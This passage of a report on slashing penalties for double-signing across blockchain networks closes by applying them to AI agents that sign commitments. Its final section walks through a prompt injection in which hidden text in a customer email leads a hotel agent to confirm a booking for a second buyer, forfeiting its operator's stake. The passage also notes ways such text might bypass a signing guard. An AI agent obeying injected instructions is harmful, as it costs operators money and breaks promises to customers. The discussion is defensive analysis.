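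The first test came within months, on 1 August 2023, when an upgrade of the consumer chain Neutron went wrong and the network halted. According to *818 Post Mortem* (Tremback, 2023), an account from the company that helped to build the system, two validators rushing to restart deleted the file that stops CometBFT from signing twice, and both double-signed. Together they had about 0.2% of the voting power, far too little for an attack, and Tremback had no doubt that the double-signing was an accident.

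If the validators had double-signed on the Hub itself, the software would have slashed them automatically. Instead, more than a week passed before a community member noticed the evidence and submitted Proposal 818 to punish them. Some voters wanted leniency because the system was new and no one had been harmed. Others replied that it didn't matter whether the double-signing was accidental. In the forum's *Prop 818 Discussion*, one participant argued that the vote existed to filter out bogus reports, and that this report was genuine. An analyst quoted in Blockworks' *Cosmos community split on how to deal with ‘accidental’ double-signing* wanted the Hub to slash first and then vote on whether to readmit the validators.

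Then Tremback's team found a mistake in the proposal. Its author had entered the block height on Neutron where the software expected the height on the Hub, so the proposal would not have slashed anyone even if it had passed. The result appears in the voting record, Cosmos Hub's *Punish Equivocation on Neutron by Pupmos and Citizen Cosmos* (2023):

| Vote | Share |
|---|---|
| No | 70.46% |
| Yes | 16.72% |
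| Abstain | 11.39% |
| No with veto | 1.43% |

Turnout was 54.18%. The figures are poor evidence of how voters felt about accidental double-signing, since some may have rejected the proposal because of the mistake.

The timetable was a problem in itself. Voting lasted two weeks and the unbonding period three, so a proposal had to be ready within a week of the offence. A delegator who began to withdraw on 1 August could collect the money on 22 August, two days before the vote closed. Tremback's team decided against a corrected proposal because the delegators who stayed would have paid more to cover the share of those who had already left.

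### Checking evidence from another chain

By then, developers were working on an automatic check, which Cosmos set out in ADR 005. Anyone can send the Hub the two conflicting votes, together with a block header from the consumer chain that supplies the validator's public key and the chain identifier. The Hub verifies the signatures itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the consumer chain's report that an offence took place.

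It still couldn't tell when the offence took place. The votes contain a block height on the consumer chain, but only the consumer chain's own records could translate that into a height on the Hub, and a malicious chain could falsify them. The timestamp is one of the unsigned entries, so it was no help either. As a result:

- The Hub could jail the validator but not slash it, because it didn't know which delegators had backed the offence.
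- It couldn't reject old evidence, and might jail a validator for something that happened years earlier.
- It didn't tombstone the offender at first. The Hub never slashes a tombstoned validator, so an attacker could have double-signed on a consumer chain to get itself banned for free, and then escaped the 5% penalty for an offence on the Hub.
- For attacks on light clients, it could handle only equivocation, and not amnesia or headers with invented contents.

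ADR 013 added slashing by accepting that some delegators would be penalized unfairly. The Hub takes 5% from everyone who is delegating to the validator when the evidence arrives or whose withdrawal is still under way. Delegators who began withdrawing the day before the offence therefore lose 5% too, though they would have lost nothing for an offence on the Hub itself. The evidence never expires, but the Hub ignores keys that the validator replaced long enough ago. According to Cosmos, later versions of the software slash, jail and tombstone these offenders.

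The chain identifier matters more when evidence of double-signing never expires. *Cryptographic equivocation slashing design*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical validator that uses its normal key on a test network called "pion-1". Years later, a real network launches under the same name. If the validator joins that network too, its honest votes on the two networks can look like double-signing. An AI agent could have the same problem if its operator gave two sets of commitments the same label.

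### Slashing that a vote can cancel

Polkadot, a network whose validators also secure other chains, combines an automatic penalty with a human veto. If *x* of its *n* active validators equivocate, each loses the following share of the stake behind it:

min((3*x*/*n*)², 1)

Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes* gives examples with 100 validators, in which one offender loses 0.09%, five lose 2.25% each, and twenty lose 36% each. The penalty follows the squared curve that Neuder and Monnot wanted for Ethereum, except that it depends on the number of offending validators instead of their stake.

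The formula is part of a scale with maximum penalties of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, set according to how dangerous the offence is and how likely it is to be deliberate. The penalty for an isolated equivocation is capped at 1%. Web3 Foundation's *Slashing mechanisms* defends such low figures by comparing them with income. Validators earn 10–20% a year on their stake, so a 1% penalty costs them roughly three to five weeks of earnings.

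The penalty takes effect after 27 days unless a public vote cancels it. On Kusama, Polkadot's experimental sister network, the protocol slashed one validator for a small equivocation caused by a test machine running with copied keys alongside the main one. The governing council refused to cancel the penalty. In another case, where the software had crashed, it cancelled the penalty because it believed the operator wasn't to blame.

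This arrangement suits accidents better than the Neutron vote did. On Polkadot, offenders lose their money unless enough people object, so a slow debate doesn't help them, whereas on Neutron they kept it unless enough people acted in time. The veto also makes the penalty uncertain. A popular validator might expect mercy, and a large enough coalition might be able to vote to spare itself.

Polkadot also plans to stop slashing delegators, whom it calls nominators, as part of its 2026 staking reforms. Only the validator's own stake would then be at risk. This would be fairer to nominators, who don't control the validator's machine, but less money would be at risk for each vote. In June, Polkadot's documentation still described the change as forthcoming.

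### Solana's move toward slashing

By mid-2025, Solana had never slashed a validator, according to *Bringing Slashing to Solana*, a guide from Helius, which provides services for the network. Solana relied on social slashing, meaning that if validators attacked, the others would have to agree outside the protocol to restart the network without the attackers' stake. That might work after a catastrophe, but nobody would restart a network over one double-signed block.

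Solana's developers planned to handle proof and penalties in separate proposals. Under the first, SIMD-0204, anyone can submit two conflicting pieces of a block signed by the same validator, and a program on the ledger checks and records them without penalizing the validator. The second, SIMD-0212, was still under discussion and would set the penalties. Offending validators would lose nothing while their combined stake stayed below about 1% of the total, 1.2% of their stake when it reached 4.66%, and all of it once it exceeded a third. Stake that signed duplicate blocks would count ten times in this calculation.

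The table compares what each offender would lose for conflicting votes, assuming equal stakes:

| Network | 1% of validators offend | More than a third offend |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | about 3% | 100% |
| Cosmos Hub | 5% | 5% |
| Polkadot | 0.09% | 100% |
| Solana (as proposed) | 0% | 100% |

Solana would also have to hold stakes for longer. It chooses block producers using stakes recorded one epoch (about two days) earlier, so a validator can withdraw its money and still be due to produce a block, with no stake left to lose. Helius suggests keeping stakes slashable for a few more days after they stop counting toward votes, which would also delay honest validators' withdrawals.

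### Why so many networks charge 5%

Alston and colleagues looked at large proof-of-stake networks and some smaller ones. Of the 75 whose double-signing penalty they could express as a percentage of stake, 63 charge between 4% and 6%. Many of these networks started from the same Cosmos code, which sets the penalty at 5% by default, so the similarity may mostly reflect developers keeping the default rather than agreeing on the right amount.

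The survey considers four explanations, including copying. Another is deliberate choice, which is most plausible where a network differs sharply from the rest. Small differences may be close to random, because the designers had little time or evidence. The exact figure may also matter less than whether people expect the network to enforce it, much as speed limits of 20 and 25 miles per hour can work equally well. The survey does not test these explanations against each other.

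Nearly twenty networks in its appendix have no penalty for double-signing, including Cardano, Avalanche, Algorand, Near and Aptos. Cardano's supporters argue that its protocol gives validators good incentives by other means. A few networks use human judgement. On one of them, Q, people who have applied for the role of "root node" propose each penalty and decide its size, under conditions written into the network's constitution.

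The survey's individual entries may be unreliable. It is from August 2025 but gives Ethereum's initial penalty as 1 ETH, which the Pectra upgrade had cut three months earlier. The survey also acknowledges that networks document their penalties poorly and that some of the variation may be measurement error.

A percentage penalty may also amount to very little money. Alston and colleagues converted the penalties into dollars, using the minimum stake wherever a network charges a percentage. Double-signing cost $1.04 or less on a fifth of the networks and no more than $52.25 on three fifths. The highest figure was $375,600. A hotel's AI agent with a small stake could pay a 5% penalty with the proceeds from one double-sold room.

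## Can a signature scheme punish equivocation without a judge?

Ethereum and Cosmos can slash automatically because their ledgers run programs that compare two votes and then move money. Bitcoin's ledger can't run such programs and can do little more than check whether a transaction has the right signatures and whether a time lock has expired. Those checks are enough to punish equivocation if two conflicting signatures together reveal the signer's private key and that key controls a deposit. Anyone who holds both signatures can then calculate the key and spend the deposit, without asking anybody to rule on the evidence.

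### Electronic cash

The idea goes back to 1988, when David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor described electronic cash that worked offline. A bank issued digital coins that it couldn't trace to their owners. An offline shop couldn't check whether a coin had already been spent, so it sent the customer a random challenge, which the customer answered by revealing some of the data hidden in the coin. The answers from one purchase revealed nothing about the customer, but if the customer spent the same coin in two shops, the two sets of answers almost certainly let the bank identify the customer.

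Ruffing and colleagues point out that this kind of cash needs a central bank and exposes the customer's name rather than a key. Someone still has to find the customer and collect the money. The researchers' own scheme exposes the key that controls money the signer has already set aside.

### Accountable assertions

Ruffing and colleagues call their signature-like object an accountable assertion. It consists of four algorithms:

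- **Gen** creates a public key and a secret key, which also works as an ordinary Bitcoin key.
- **Assert** takes the secret key, a context and a statement, and produces an assertion.
- **Verify** lets anyone with the public key check the assertion.
- **Extract** takes two assertions of different statements in the same context and returns the secret key.

The context can be any label and the statement any text, so the scheme isn't limited to votes on blocks. It has to satisfy two security properties. Extractability means that Extract recovers the key from any two valid, conflicting assertions that someone can feasibly make. Secrecy means that nobody can feasibly find the key of a signer who makes only one statement per context, even by choosing what the signer asserts. The secrecy proof covers only assertions. Ruffing and colleagues were confident that the same key could also safely sign Bitcoin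 transactions, but did not prove it.

The construction uses chameleon hashes. An ordinary hash function turns a message into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same fingerprint. With a chameleon hash, the owner of a secret number *x* can find such messages. The fingerprint of a message *m* is *g*ᵐ*X*ʳ, where *g* is a public constant, *X* = *g*ˣ is the public key and *r* is a random number. To switch to a message *m*′ without changing the fingerprint, the owner picks *r*′ so that *m* + *xr* = *m*′ + *xr*′. Anyone who sees both (*m*, *r*) and (*m*′, *r*′) can then compute *x* = (*m* − *m*′)/(*r*′ − *r*).

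The scheme arranges these fingerprints in a tree 64 levels deep, with a leaf for each context, and the public key fixes the top of the tree. To assert a statement, the signer uses *x* to fit it into the right leaf without changing the top. Asserting a second statement in the same leaf gives two different messages the same fingerprint somewhere on the path to the top, which reveals *x*. The tree is too large to store, so the software calculates only the branch it needs.

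On a laptop processor, making an assertion took about 9 milliseconds and checking one took 4. Each assertion is 4,160 bytes, so 10,000 of them need about 42 MB. Ruffing's 2019 dissertation, *Cryptography for Bitcoin and Friends*, reports 3.9 and 1.8 milliseconds for a revised version. These speeds would be fast enough for an online shop, although the assertions are many times larger than ordinary signatures.

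Assertions are also weaker than signatures in that an attacker may be able to turn an assertion into a valid one for a related context. If the signer then innocently made a different statement in that context, the two assertions would expose the key. The signer's software therefore remembers which leaves it has used and refuses to reuse them. In the 2015 version, it could also refuse a harmless request because two contexts happened to share a leaf, but the chance of this in 10,000 assertions was less than one in a hundred billion.

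Bertram Poettering and Douglas Stebila had already proposed something stronger in 2014, called double-authentication-preventing signatures. These also reveal the key when someone signs two statements in one context, but attackers can't forge them. Their first version took 6.7 seconds to sign and didn't work with Bitcoin keys. Ruffing and colleagues showed that a variant of their own scheme is also double-authentication-preventing and signs in 23 milliseconds. Later versions by other researchers are even faster, but Ruffing found that several don't fit Bitcoin's keys or need public keys that grow with the number of contexts.

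He also warned that, in their basic form, all the known schemes guarantee extraction only if the signer created the keys honestly. A signer who plans to equivocate may therefore be able to prevent extraction by creating the keys dishonestly. Accountable assertions avoid this problem by guaranteeing only that others can recover the Bitcoin key, which controls the money.

### The deposit

The key is useless to others if the signer can empty the deposit just before equivocating. Ruffing and colleagues therefore lock the deposit until a set date, and recipients ignore any assertion that arrives after that date.

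In one design, the deposit has a named beneficiary. Before a set date, a withdrawal needs both the signer's and the beneficiary's signatures. After that date, the signer's is enough. Recipients forward the assertions they receive to the beneficiary, who compares them. If two conflict, the beneficiary extracts the signer's key from them, supplies both signatures and takes the money.

In the other, nobody can touch the deposit before the date, and the signer's key alone unlocks it afterwards. If the key has leaked by then, every miner will try to pay the deposit to itself. The person who discovered the equivocation probably gets nothing, and the signer can join the race by mining too. If the signer has a share *f* of the network's computing power, with *f* below one half, the chance of winning the deposit back is *f*/(1 − *f*). For an expected loss of at least *p*, the deposit must therefore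 be at least

*p*(1 − *f*)/(1 − 2*f*)

A signer with a quarter of the computing power would need to deposit 1.5*p*. The signer could also secretly prepare a block that returns the deposit, and equivocate only after finding one. Ruffing and colleagues add a safety margin of about an hour before the money unlocks, so that the signer would need to prepare several blocks in advance.

They suggested several uses, most of them for services that keep public append-only logs:

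- **Cloud storage.** The context is a revision number and the statement is a fingerprint of the files. If the provider shows two employees different versions of revision 70, their company collects the deposit.
- **App stores.** A store loses its deposit if it sends different users different programs under the same version number. It then has to find money for a new deposit, while an honest competitor can reuse the old one.
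- **Social networks.** A user of the Chinese service Sina Weibo claimed that it hid his posts from everyone except him. A network could sign a numbered history of each page, so that two users who saw different histories would have proof.
- **Bus tickets.** A passenger pays from a prepaid account on buses that have no internet connection. Each bus signs the new balance and gives it a revision number.

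In the last case, a passenger could show the same old balance on two buses. To prevent this, each bus makes the passenger sign a new ticket number, with the revision number as the context. A passenger who uses one balance twice therefore signs two ticket numbers in the same context. The company finds the conflict when the buses connect at night, takes the deposit and blacklists the passenger. The penalty only has to exceed the gain from a day of free rides. Like the two buyers of the last hotel room, the buses can't check with each other at the time of sale.

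Ruffing notes that on ledgers that support richer programs, such as Ethereum, ordinary signatures are enough evidence and nobody needs to extract a key. Extracting the key is mainly useful when the money is on a ledger like Bitcoin's.

### Calculating the key from two signatures

Bitcoin's Schnorr signatures can do the same job in much less space. In *Bitcoin Staking*, Dong, Tse and colleagues (2026) turned them into what they call extractable one-time signatures, which protect the Babylon network.

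To sign a message with the secret key *x*, the signer picks a secret random number *k* and calculates *r* = *g*ᵏ. Hashing *r* together with the message gives a number *e*. The signature consists of *r* and

*s* = *k* + *ex*

where the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. One signature gives one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *x*. But if the signer uses the same *k* for two different messages, there are two equations:

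*s*₁ = *k* + *e*₁*x*

*s*₂ = *k* + *e*₂*x*

Subtracting them removes *k*:

*x* = (*s*₂ − *s*₁)/(*e*₂ − *e*₁)

Here is an example modulo 101, in which *x* = 17, *k* = 42, *e*₁ = 5 and *e*₂ = 9:

*s*₁ = 42 + 5 × 17 = 127 = 26

*s*₂ = 42 + 9 × 17 = 195 = 94

*x* = (94 − 26)/(9 − 5) = 68/4 = 17

An observer who sees only the first signature learns that 26 = *k* + 5*x* (mod 101). Every possible key *x* has a *k* that fits, such as *x* = 17 with *k* = 42, or *x* = 3 with *k* = 11. An attacker could test each guess against the public key, which is easy with 101 possible keys but infeasible with Bitcoin's roughly 2²⁵⁶.

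Ordinary signing software must never use the same *k* twice, but Babylon requires a validator to reuse *k* if it signs twice for one block height. Validators publish a hash of *r* on Bitcoin for each upcoming height, and everyone rejects signatures with any other *r*. Otherwise, a validator could choose a new *k* for its second signature and avoid exposing its private key.

These signatures take 64 bytes, compared with 4,160 for an accountable assertion, but the signer has to prepare every context in advance. That is easy for numbered blocks, and a single fingerprint can cover a long list of them. A hotel would have to prepare a value for every room and night, whereas accountable assertions would let it use new labels at any time.

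Once the key is public, it is also harder to tell who was cheated. Anyone who knows *x* = 17 can recover *k* = 26 − 5 × 17 = 42 from the first signature and forge a signature on a third statement in the same context. They can do the same in every other context where the signer has signed once. Later conflicts therefore don't prove that the signer equivocated, unless someone recorded the signatures before the leak.

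### Why Babylon adds another round of votes

Babylon is a proof-of-stake network, launched in April 2025, whose stake consists of bitcoins that stay on Bitcoin's ledger. Blockworks' *Let's talk Bitcoin staking* quotes David Tse, one of the designers, as saying that people often consider it insecure to move bitcoins to another ledger through a "bridge". According to Dong and colleagues, about 58,000 bitcoins worth some $4 billion secured Babylon in April 2026 and earned their owners only 0.05% a year.

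Exposing keys wouldn't punish every attack on an ordinary voting protocol. In the amnesia attack on Cosmos networks, validators finalize block X in one round and block Y in a later one, so their votes have different contexts and wouldn't expose their keys. The same is true of Ethereum's surround votes.

Babylon solves this by adding a final round of signatures. After validators agree on a block, they sign it again with an extractable signature whose context is the block height alone. The block becomes final when validators with more than two thirds of the stake have signed. X and Y can both become final at the same height only if validators with more than a third of the stake sign both, whatever happened in the earlier rounds. The extra round adds little delay, and it lets anyone prove the offence with two signatures, without the hearing that would otherwise be needed.

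### Stopping the offender from claiming the deposit

The signer knows the secret key before anyone else does. Babylon Labs, the company behind the network, illustrates the problem in its explainer *Bitcoin Staking 101*. If Alice stakes one bitcoin under a contract that lets her key spend the coin as a penalty, she could use that clause to pay the "penalty" to herself.

Babylon therefore lets the penalty go only to a burn address, whose key nobody has. Alice gains nothing by acting first, and others have no reason to race her for the money. Naming a beneficiary, as Ruffing and colleagues do, also prevents a race, but the beneficiary could be working with the signer.

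Bitcoin can't yet enforce covenants, which are rules about where a coin may go next, so Babylon uses a committee instead. When someone stakes a coin, the committee signs a transaction that would burn it, and anyone who later learns the validator's key can complete that transaction. In Dong and colleagues' design, every committee member has to sign, so one honest member can stop the others from approving a transaction that avoids the burn, though one missing member can also delay new stakes.

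Their test system required only six signatures from nine members. Zellic's *Babylon node module-wise reviewed parameters*, part of a security audit, lists the same numbers for Babylon's test network. Six dishonest members could then help an offender escape, so at least four of the nine must be honest.

The committee isn't meant to act as a judge, since it signs before there is any evidence. Dong and colleagues argue that even a wholly dishonest committee couldn't slash an honest validator because it doesn't have the validator's key. However, *Bitcoin staking*, an overview in Babylon Labs' official documentation, describes the committee as slashing by majority when it detects misconduct. That description may just be loose wording, as it conflicts with the contract in the company's explainer, which also requires the validator's key.

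Burned money can't be used to pay whoever reports an offence. Babylon relies on monitoring programs, and Zellic's *Vigilante BTC staking tracker* describes one that slashes an offending validator along with the coins that other people delegated to it.

With delegation, a validator could also use its key to burn one customer's coins and spare the rest. Zellic explains that the committee encrypts its signatures on the penalty transactions to the validator's key. Completing one of these signatures reveals that key, so the validator can't burn one customer's coins without exposing all the other customers' coins to slashing.

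### Keeping the deposit in place

Babylon's votes and stakes are on different ledgers, so an attacker might withdraw its bitcoins while Babylon still counts its votes. The attacker could then sign two conflicting blocks, and the key this exposed would no longer unlock any bitcoins.

To prevent this, Babylon's blocks record the fingerprint of a recent Bitcoin block, which determines who may vote, and Bitcoin records fingerprints of Babylon's blocks. Users reject a Babylon block signed by an old set of validators unless its fingerprint appeared on Bitcoin in time. The committee must also approve early withdrawals, which ensures that the coins go through an unbonding period, according to Babylon Labs' *Bitcoin staking scripts*.

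Dong and colleagues calculate that this period can be much shorter than the weeks that many proof-of-stake networks require:

| Bitcoin fees per year | Unbonding period |
|---|---|
| about $5,500 | 9 hours |
| about $740 | 19 hours |
| about $910 | 29 hours |
| about $120 | 39 hours |

The third option costs more than the second because it pays for frequent fingerprints, but it takes longer because it doesn't pay Bitcoin's miners to include them quickly. Zellic reports varying settings for Babylon itself. One part of its audit gives 101 Bitcoin blocks, or about 17 hours, while the test network's minimum was 1,008 blocks, or about a week.

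The software can still handle this incorrectly. *State changes at the boundary*, by the security firm OpenZeppelin, describes a flaw that let a validator keep its voting power after its stake had expired or left. Zellic's *BTC reorg would lead to slash avoidance* describes a risk that Bitcoin might abandon a recent block containing the penalty, and the monitoring program wouldn't check for this. The program wasn't yet in use, and deliberately causing such a reversal would be expensive.

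### A penalty fixed in advance

A key is either secret or exposed, so the signature scheme can't impose a smaller penalty for an accident. A validator whose backup machine signs a second block by mistake exposes its key just as an attacker who double-signs on purpose does. If it uses the same key for other bitcoins, it may lose those too, which is why Dong and colleagues recommend a separate key for staking.

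Their design burns the whole stake, but the software's penalty transaction, as described in Zellic's *Transaction generation and signing*, burns only a set fraction and returns the rest to the owner, minus a fee. The fraction was 5% on the test network. The refund is safe because the key that controls it is separate from the leaked one.

The committee signs this transaction when the owner stakes the coins, so the penalty can't grow with the number of offenders the way Ethereum's does. If the live network also charges 5%, validators with a third of the 58,000 bitcoins would lose only about 970 of their 19,300 for finalizing two conflicting blocks. Someone who wanted different penalties for small and large promises could use a separate key and deposit for each.

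There seems to be no public report of slashing on Babylon so far. The evidence on how well the mechanism works therefore comes mainly from proofs, tests and audits, and the audits found most of the problems in the surrounding software. Coinspect's audit (2025), from the month before the launch, listed one flaw that could make the network miss a slashing after a change of settings, and another that let an attacker avoid losing bitcoins by wrapping one message inside another. Zellic's *Babylon Genesis Chain Blockchain Security Assessment* (2025), from the same month, begins with an accidental key exposure, in which code for the encrypted signatures reused a random number and allowed others to recover a signing key.

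## Do slashing penalties fall on attackers or on operators who make mistakes?

Almost all the validators that Ethereum has slashed belonged to operators who made a mistake. Rated Network's *Slashings*, a running count, listed 573 slashed validators in June 2026. About 2.26 million validators had registered by then, judging by the block explorer Beaconscan and the fact that Ethereum numbers validators in order of registration. Ethereum has therefore slashed roughly one validator in 4,000, or 0.025%. The share is 0.06% of the 947,144 validators that Rated Network's *Network Views* showed as active in May 2026, but that total excludes all validators that have left since 2020, including the slashed ones.

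*Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) attributes 230 of the 248 slashings up to 15 May 2023 to conflicting votes and the other 18 to conflicting blocks. Block offences are more common than one would expect, given that a validator votes every 6.4 minutes but proposes a block only once every few months. This is probably because two machines with the same key often cast identical votes, which break no rule, but almost never build identical blocks.

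The same study found that the network identified 81% of offences within ten slots, or two minutes. *Don't Trust, Verify* traced all the apparently unpunished offences in an earlier preliminary draft, He and Li's *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus* (2022), to errors in the single block explorer that supplied its data. The draft had reported that more than 75% of slashable offences went unpunished. Smaller errors persist in block explorers. MigaLabs' *Slashed Validators Discrepancies in popular Block Explorers* (2024) describes one explorer that listed two validators as slashed twice, which the protocol doesn't allow.

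Edgington writes in eth2book that, as far as anyone can tell, every slashing but one came from an operator running the same key on two machines. The exception is the proposer that signed two blocks in 2023 to take money from traders. Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* attributes all 414 slashings up to February 2024 to operational errors, which overlooks that attack. The ledger doesn't record motives, so these judgements rest on what operators said afterwards and on the fact that an isolated double vote earns nothing.

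Slashing punishes careless operators partly by design. Edgington notes that Buterin's rationale for the rule against proposing two blocks was to discourage people from running a main machine and a backup at the same time.

Rated also sorts the slashed validators by the size of their operator. Subtracting its totals for different periods gives this history:

| Validators run by the operator | Year to June 2026 | Year before | Earlier | Total |
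|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 | 1 | 0 | 242 | 243 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| 10 to 100 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 23 |
| Solo stakers | 26 | 36 | 165 | 227 |
| All | 92 | 50 | 431 | 573 |

The largest operators account for 42% of all slashed validators but for only one in the last two years, so they seem to have learned how to avoid slashing. Solo stakers are still regularly slashed for mistakes. Kraken, Bitcoin Suisse and Ankr account for 257 of the 573 slashed validators. Slashings come in batches because, as Iashin points out, keys under the same management system share the same risk. In the worst incident in Rated's count, 77 validators were slashed.

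### The slashings of 10 September 2025

The largest recent batch of slashings involved SSV, a network that splits each validator's key among several operators. Early reports disagreed about how many validators were slashed and who was responsible. Cryptonewz (2025) counted 39. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* counted 40 and reported that StakeFi, Allnodes and SSV were suspected before ledger data pointed to the staking company Ankr.

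SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports two incidents, the first involving one validator and the second 39. The protocol slashed the single validator at 11:51 UTC. The second wave began at 13:17, and within eight minutes SSV's engineers had established that all 39 validators belonged to one cluster, a group of four operators that each hold part of the validators' keys. They contacted the owner, Ankr, at 13:38, and by 13:45 Ankr had shut down the affected operators. Two hours later Ankr confirmed that it had mistakenly started a parallel copy of the validators outside SSV during maintenance.

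SSV had an interest in clearing its own software, but Ankr's admission supports SSV's account. EthStaker's *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025), an incident note from a community of Ethereum stakers, also attributes the slashing to operator error.

The cause of the single slashing was still unknown when SSV published its account. The validator had signed two different votes for the same epoch, but SSV's logs contained only one of them. Cryptonewz reported that the validator's owner had moved it from Allnodes two months earlier, and that a second set-up might still have been running. So 39 of the 40 slashings have a confirmed cause, and the remaining one probably had a similar cause.

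The closest Cosmos parallel to Ankr's case is the double-signing on Neutron in 2023. The two Neutron operators had deleted their record of past signatures, whereas Ankr had two sets of machines, and the records of one set did not cover the other.

### How one key ends up on two machines

Operators usually get into this situation while trying to be more reliable. Blocknative's *A Staker's Guide to Ethereum Slashing & Other Penalties* describes the common ways:

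- **Failover.** A monitoring program loses its own connection to the main machine and starts the backup while the main machine is still voting.
- **Migration.** The operator moves a validator to new hardware or different software but leaves its signing history behind. The new machine then has no record of a vote that the old one cast a few minutes earlier.
- **Temporary storage.** The validator runs in a cloud container whose disk is wiped at each restart, and the signing history goes with it.

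Blocknative adds that software bugs, including trouble with time servers, have caused mass slashings on test networks.

A backup machine protects against a very small loss. At the rates in Neuder and Monnot's example, a 32 ETH validator that is offline for a day loses about 0.002 ETH. If it is the only validator to double-sign, it loses about 40 times as much and must leave the network. Blocknative therefore advises operators to accept some downtime. Preston Van Loon, an Ethereum developer quoted by CryptoSlate on the September slashings, also named keys running in several environments as the usual cause.

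### The defences and how they fail

The basic defence is a local record of everything the validator has signed. According to He and Li, all Ethereum validator software keeps one by default and checks each new message against it before sending anything. The record can be as small as the latest source and target epochs the validator has signed. If the software refuses any vote whose source is earlier or whose target isn't later, it can never cast a double vote or a surround vote, because a double vote repeats a target epoch and a surround vote needs an earlier source or target.

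He and Li conclude from this that a validator that commits an offence must have disabled the protection or altered its software. That conclusion is too strong. SSV's logs for the September slashings contained no double-signing, and a parallel copy of a validator running elsewhere could have kept an equally clean record, because the conflict appears only when someone compares the two records.

A remote signer deals with this by keeping the key and the record on one separate machine. The main and backup validators can then run at the same time, because both must get every signature from the signer, which rejects the second of two conflicting requests. But when the signer fails, neither validator can vote, which tempts the operator to set up a second signer with its own copy of the key and so recreate the original problem. Restoring the signer from yesterday's backup is just as dangerous, since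 the restored record lacks today's votes. The signer must also save each entry before it releases the signature, or a crash between the two steps leaves a signed vote with no record.

The third option is to split the key. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, describes how several operators each hold a share and agree on what to sign. If any three of four shares make a signature, two conflicting signatures need six contributions from four operators. At least two operators must therefore contribute to both, so one faulty machine can't double-sign alone. The arrangement fails if a complete copy of the key exists somewhere else, as it did at Ankr. It is also weaker when one company controls all the shares. Ankr could apparently shut down all four affected operators itself, so they may not have been very independent.

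### The same accidents with AI agents

An AI agent can equivocate because of any of these accidents, and a few new ones. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in which the language model controls private keys directly or has delegated authority to sign. If the hotel agent's model can sign without restriction, it could promise its one free room on 3 June to two guests.

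The hotel gets many enquiries, so it runs ten copies of the agent with the same key. One copy promises the room to buyer X while another promises it to Y. Each behaved correctly given what it had seen, just like Ankr's two sets of machines. Copying is riskier here than with validators because the hotel does it deliberately, whereas an operator runs a second validator by mistake.

Next, suppose there is only one copy. It signs a commitment to X and crashes before the software marks the task as done, so the software runs the task again. A validator isn't slashed for signing exactly the same vote twice, but a language model may word its answer differently the second time, or offer the room at €175 instead of €180. The agent has then signed two different statements for the same room and night, even though it dealt only with X.

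An agent can also lose an earlier promise without crashing. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so software often replaces the older part of a long negotiation with a summary. If the summary leaves out the promise to X, the agent may offer the room to Y. This resembles the container whose disk is wiped, except that there is no restart for anyone to notice.

Finally, an attacker may deliberately cause the second signature. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a customer's email. The attacker might write that X has cancelled and instruct the agent to confirm the room for Y. Mao and colleagues trace how such an attack on the model can lead to unauthorized transfers of money. If the operator has posted a stake, the attacker can make it lose that stake without receiving the room, because the second signature is enough to trigger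 the penalty.

That would allow extortion as well. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) considers an attacker who can credibly threaten to get a victim's validators slashed. Someone who had found a reliable prompt injection against a hotel's agent could threaten the hotel in the same way. Who should bear the loss from a hijacked agent is a separate question.

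The remote signer carries over to all four cases almost unchanged. The operator puts the key in a small conventional program, a signing guard, which the model can call but can't alter. When the model requests a signature on "room 12, 3 June, buyer Y", the guard looks up the context, finds a commitment to buyer X, and refuses. It does so whether the request came from another copy, a second attempt, a faulty summary or an attacker's email, and it doesn't have to identify which. Mao and colleagues likewise recommend putting payment authorization in a separate layer, alongside measures to harden the model against malicious prompts.

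When the software repeats a task, the guard should return the signature it has already made instead of signing a reworded version. It also has to keep a record of every context until the commitment expires, which is longer than a validator needs. Epochs come in order, so a validator can refuse everything older than its last vote, but a hotel may sell a room for 3 June after selling one for 10 August.

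The guard must also detect when two commitments concern the same thing. If the agent sells "room 12" to X and "the double with a sea view" to Y, the guard treats these as two contexts and signs both, even though they are the same room. A fixed list of rooms would solve this for a hotel. For an agent that sells consulting time or negotiates joint projects, drawing up such a list might be most of the work.

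The guard doesn't stop a bad first signature. An attacker could persuade the agent to sell the room for €1 before any real buyer arrives, and the guard would then stop the agent from selling it to anyone else. If the model can read the key, or the agent's account can reset the record, injected text might bypass the guard.

Splitting the key also works for agents, as long as each machine that holds a share checks its own record before signing. Sales take longer to close because several machines have to respond. Agents can also accept downtime to avoid signing conflicting commitments, but a hotel whose agent refuses to sign loses a booking, which may be worth far more than the 0.002 ETH that a validator loses in a day offline.

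Operators will have to pay for these precautions or risk losing money without having cheated anyone. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024) argues that strict slashing makes a given set of validators more secure but weakens the network by discouraging honest people from joining. The best penalty depends on how strongly it discourages them. A large hotel chain can run a careful guard, but a guesthouse that rents its agent can't easily check how the key is stored and might decide not to offer staked commitments.

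### Does slashing deter attacks?

Ethereum's slashing record contains hundreds of accidents and one known attack for profit. Supporters of slashing can take the rarity of attacks as a sign that it deters them. *STAKESURE* (2024) considers an outsider bribing validators who hold a third of the stake. If the attack fails, those validators lose their deposits, so the bribe has to compensate them for that risk. With 37.9 million ETH staked in May 2026, those deposits come to about 12.6 million ETH. Detection is also quick. The one known attacker acted when the gain was far larger than the penalty, as deterrence theory predicts.

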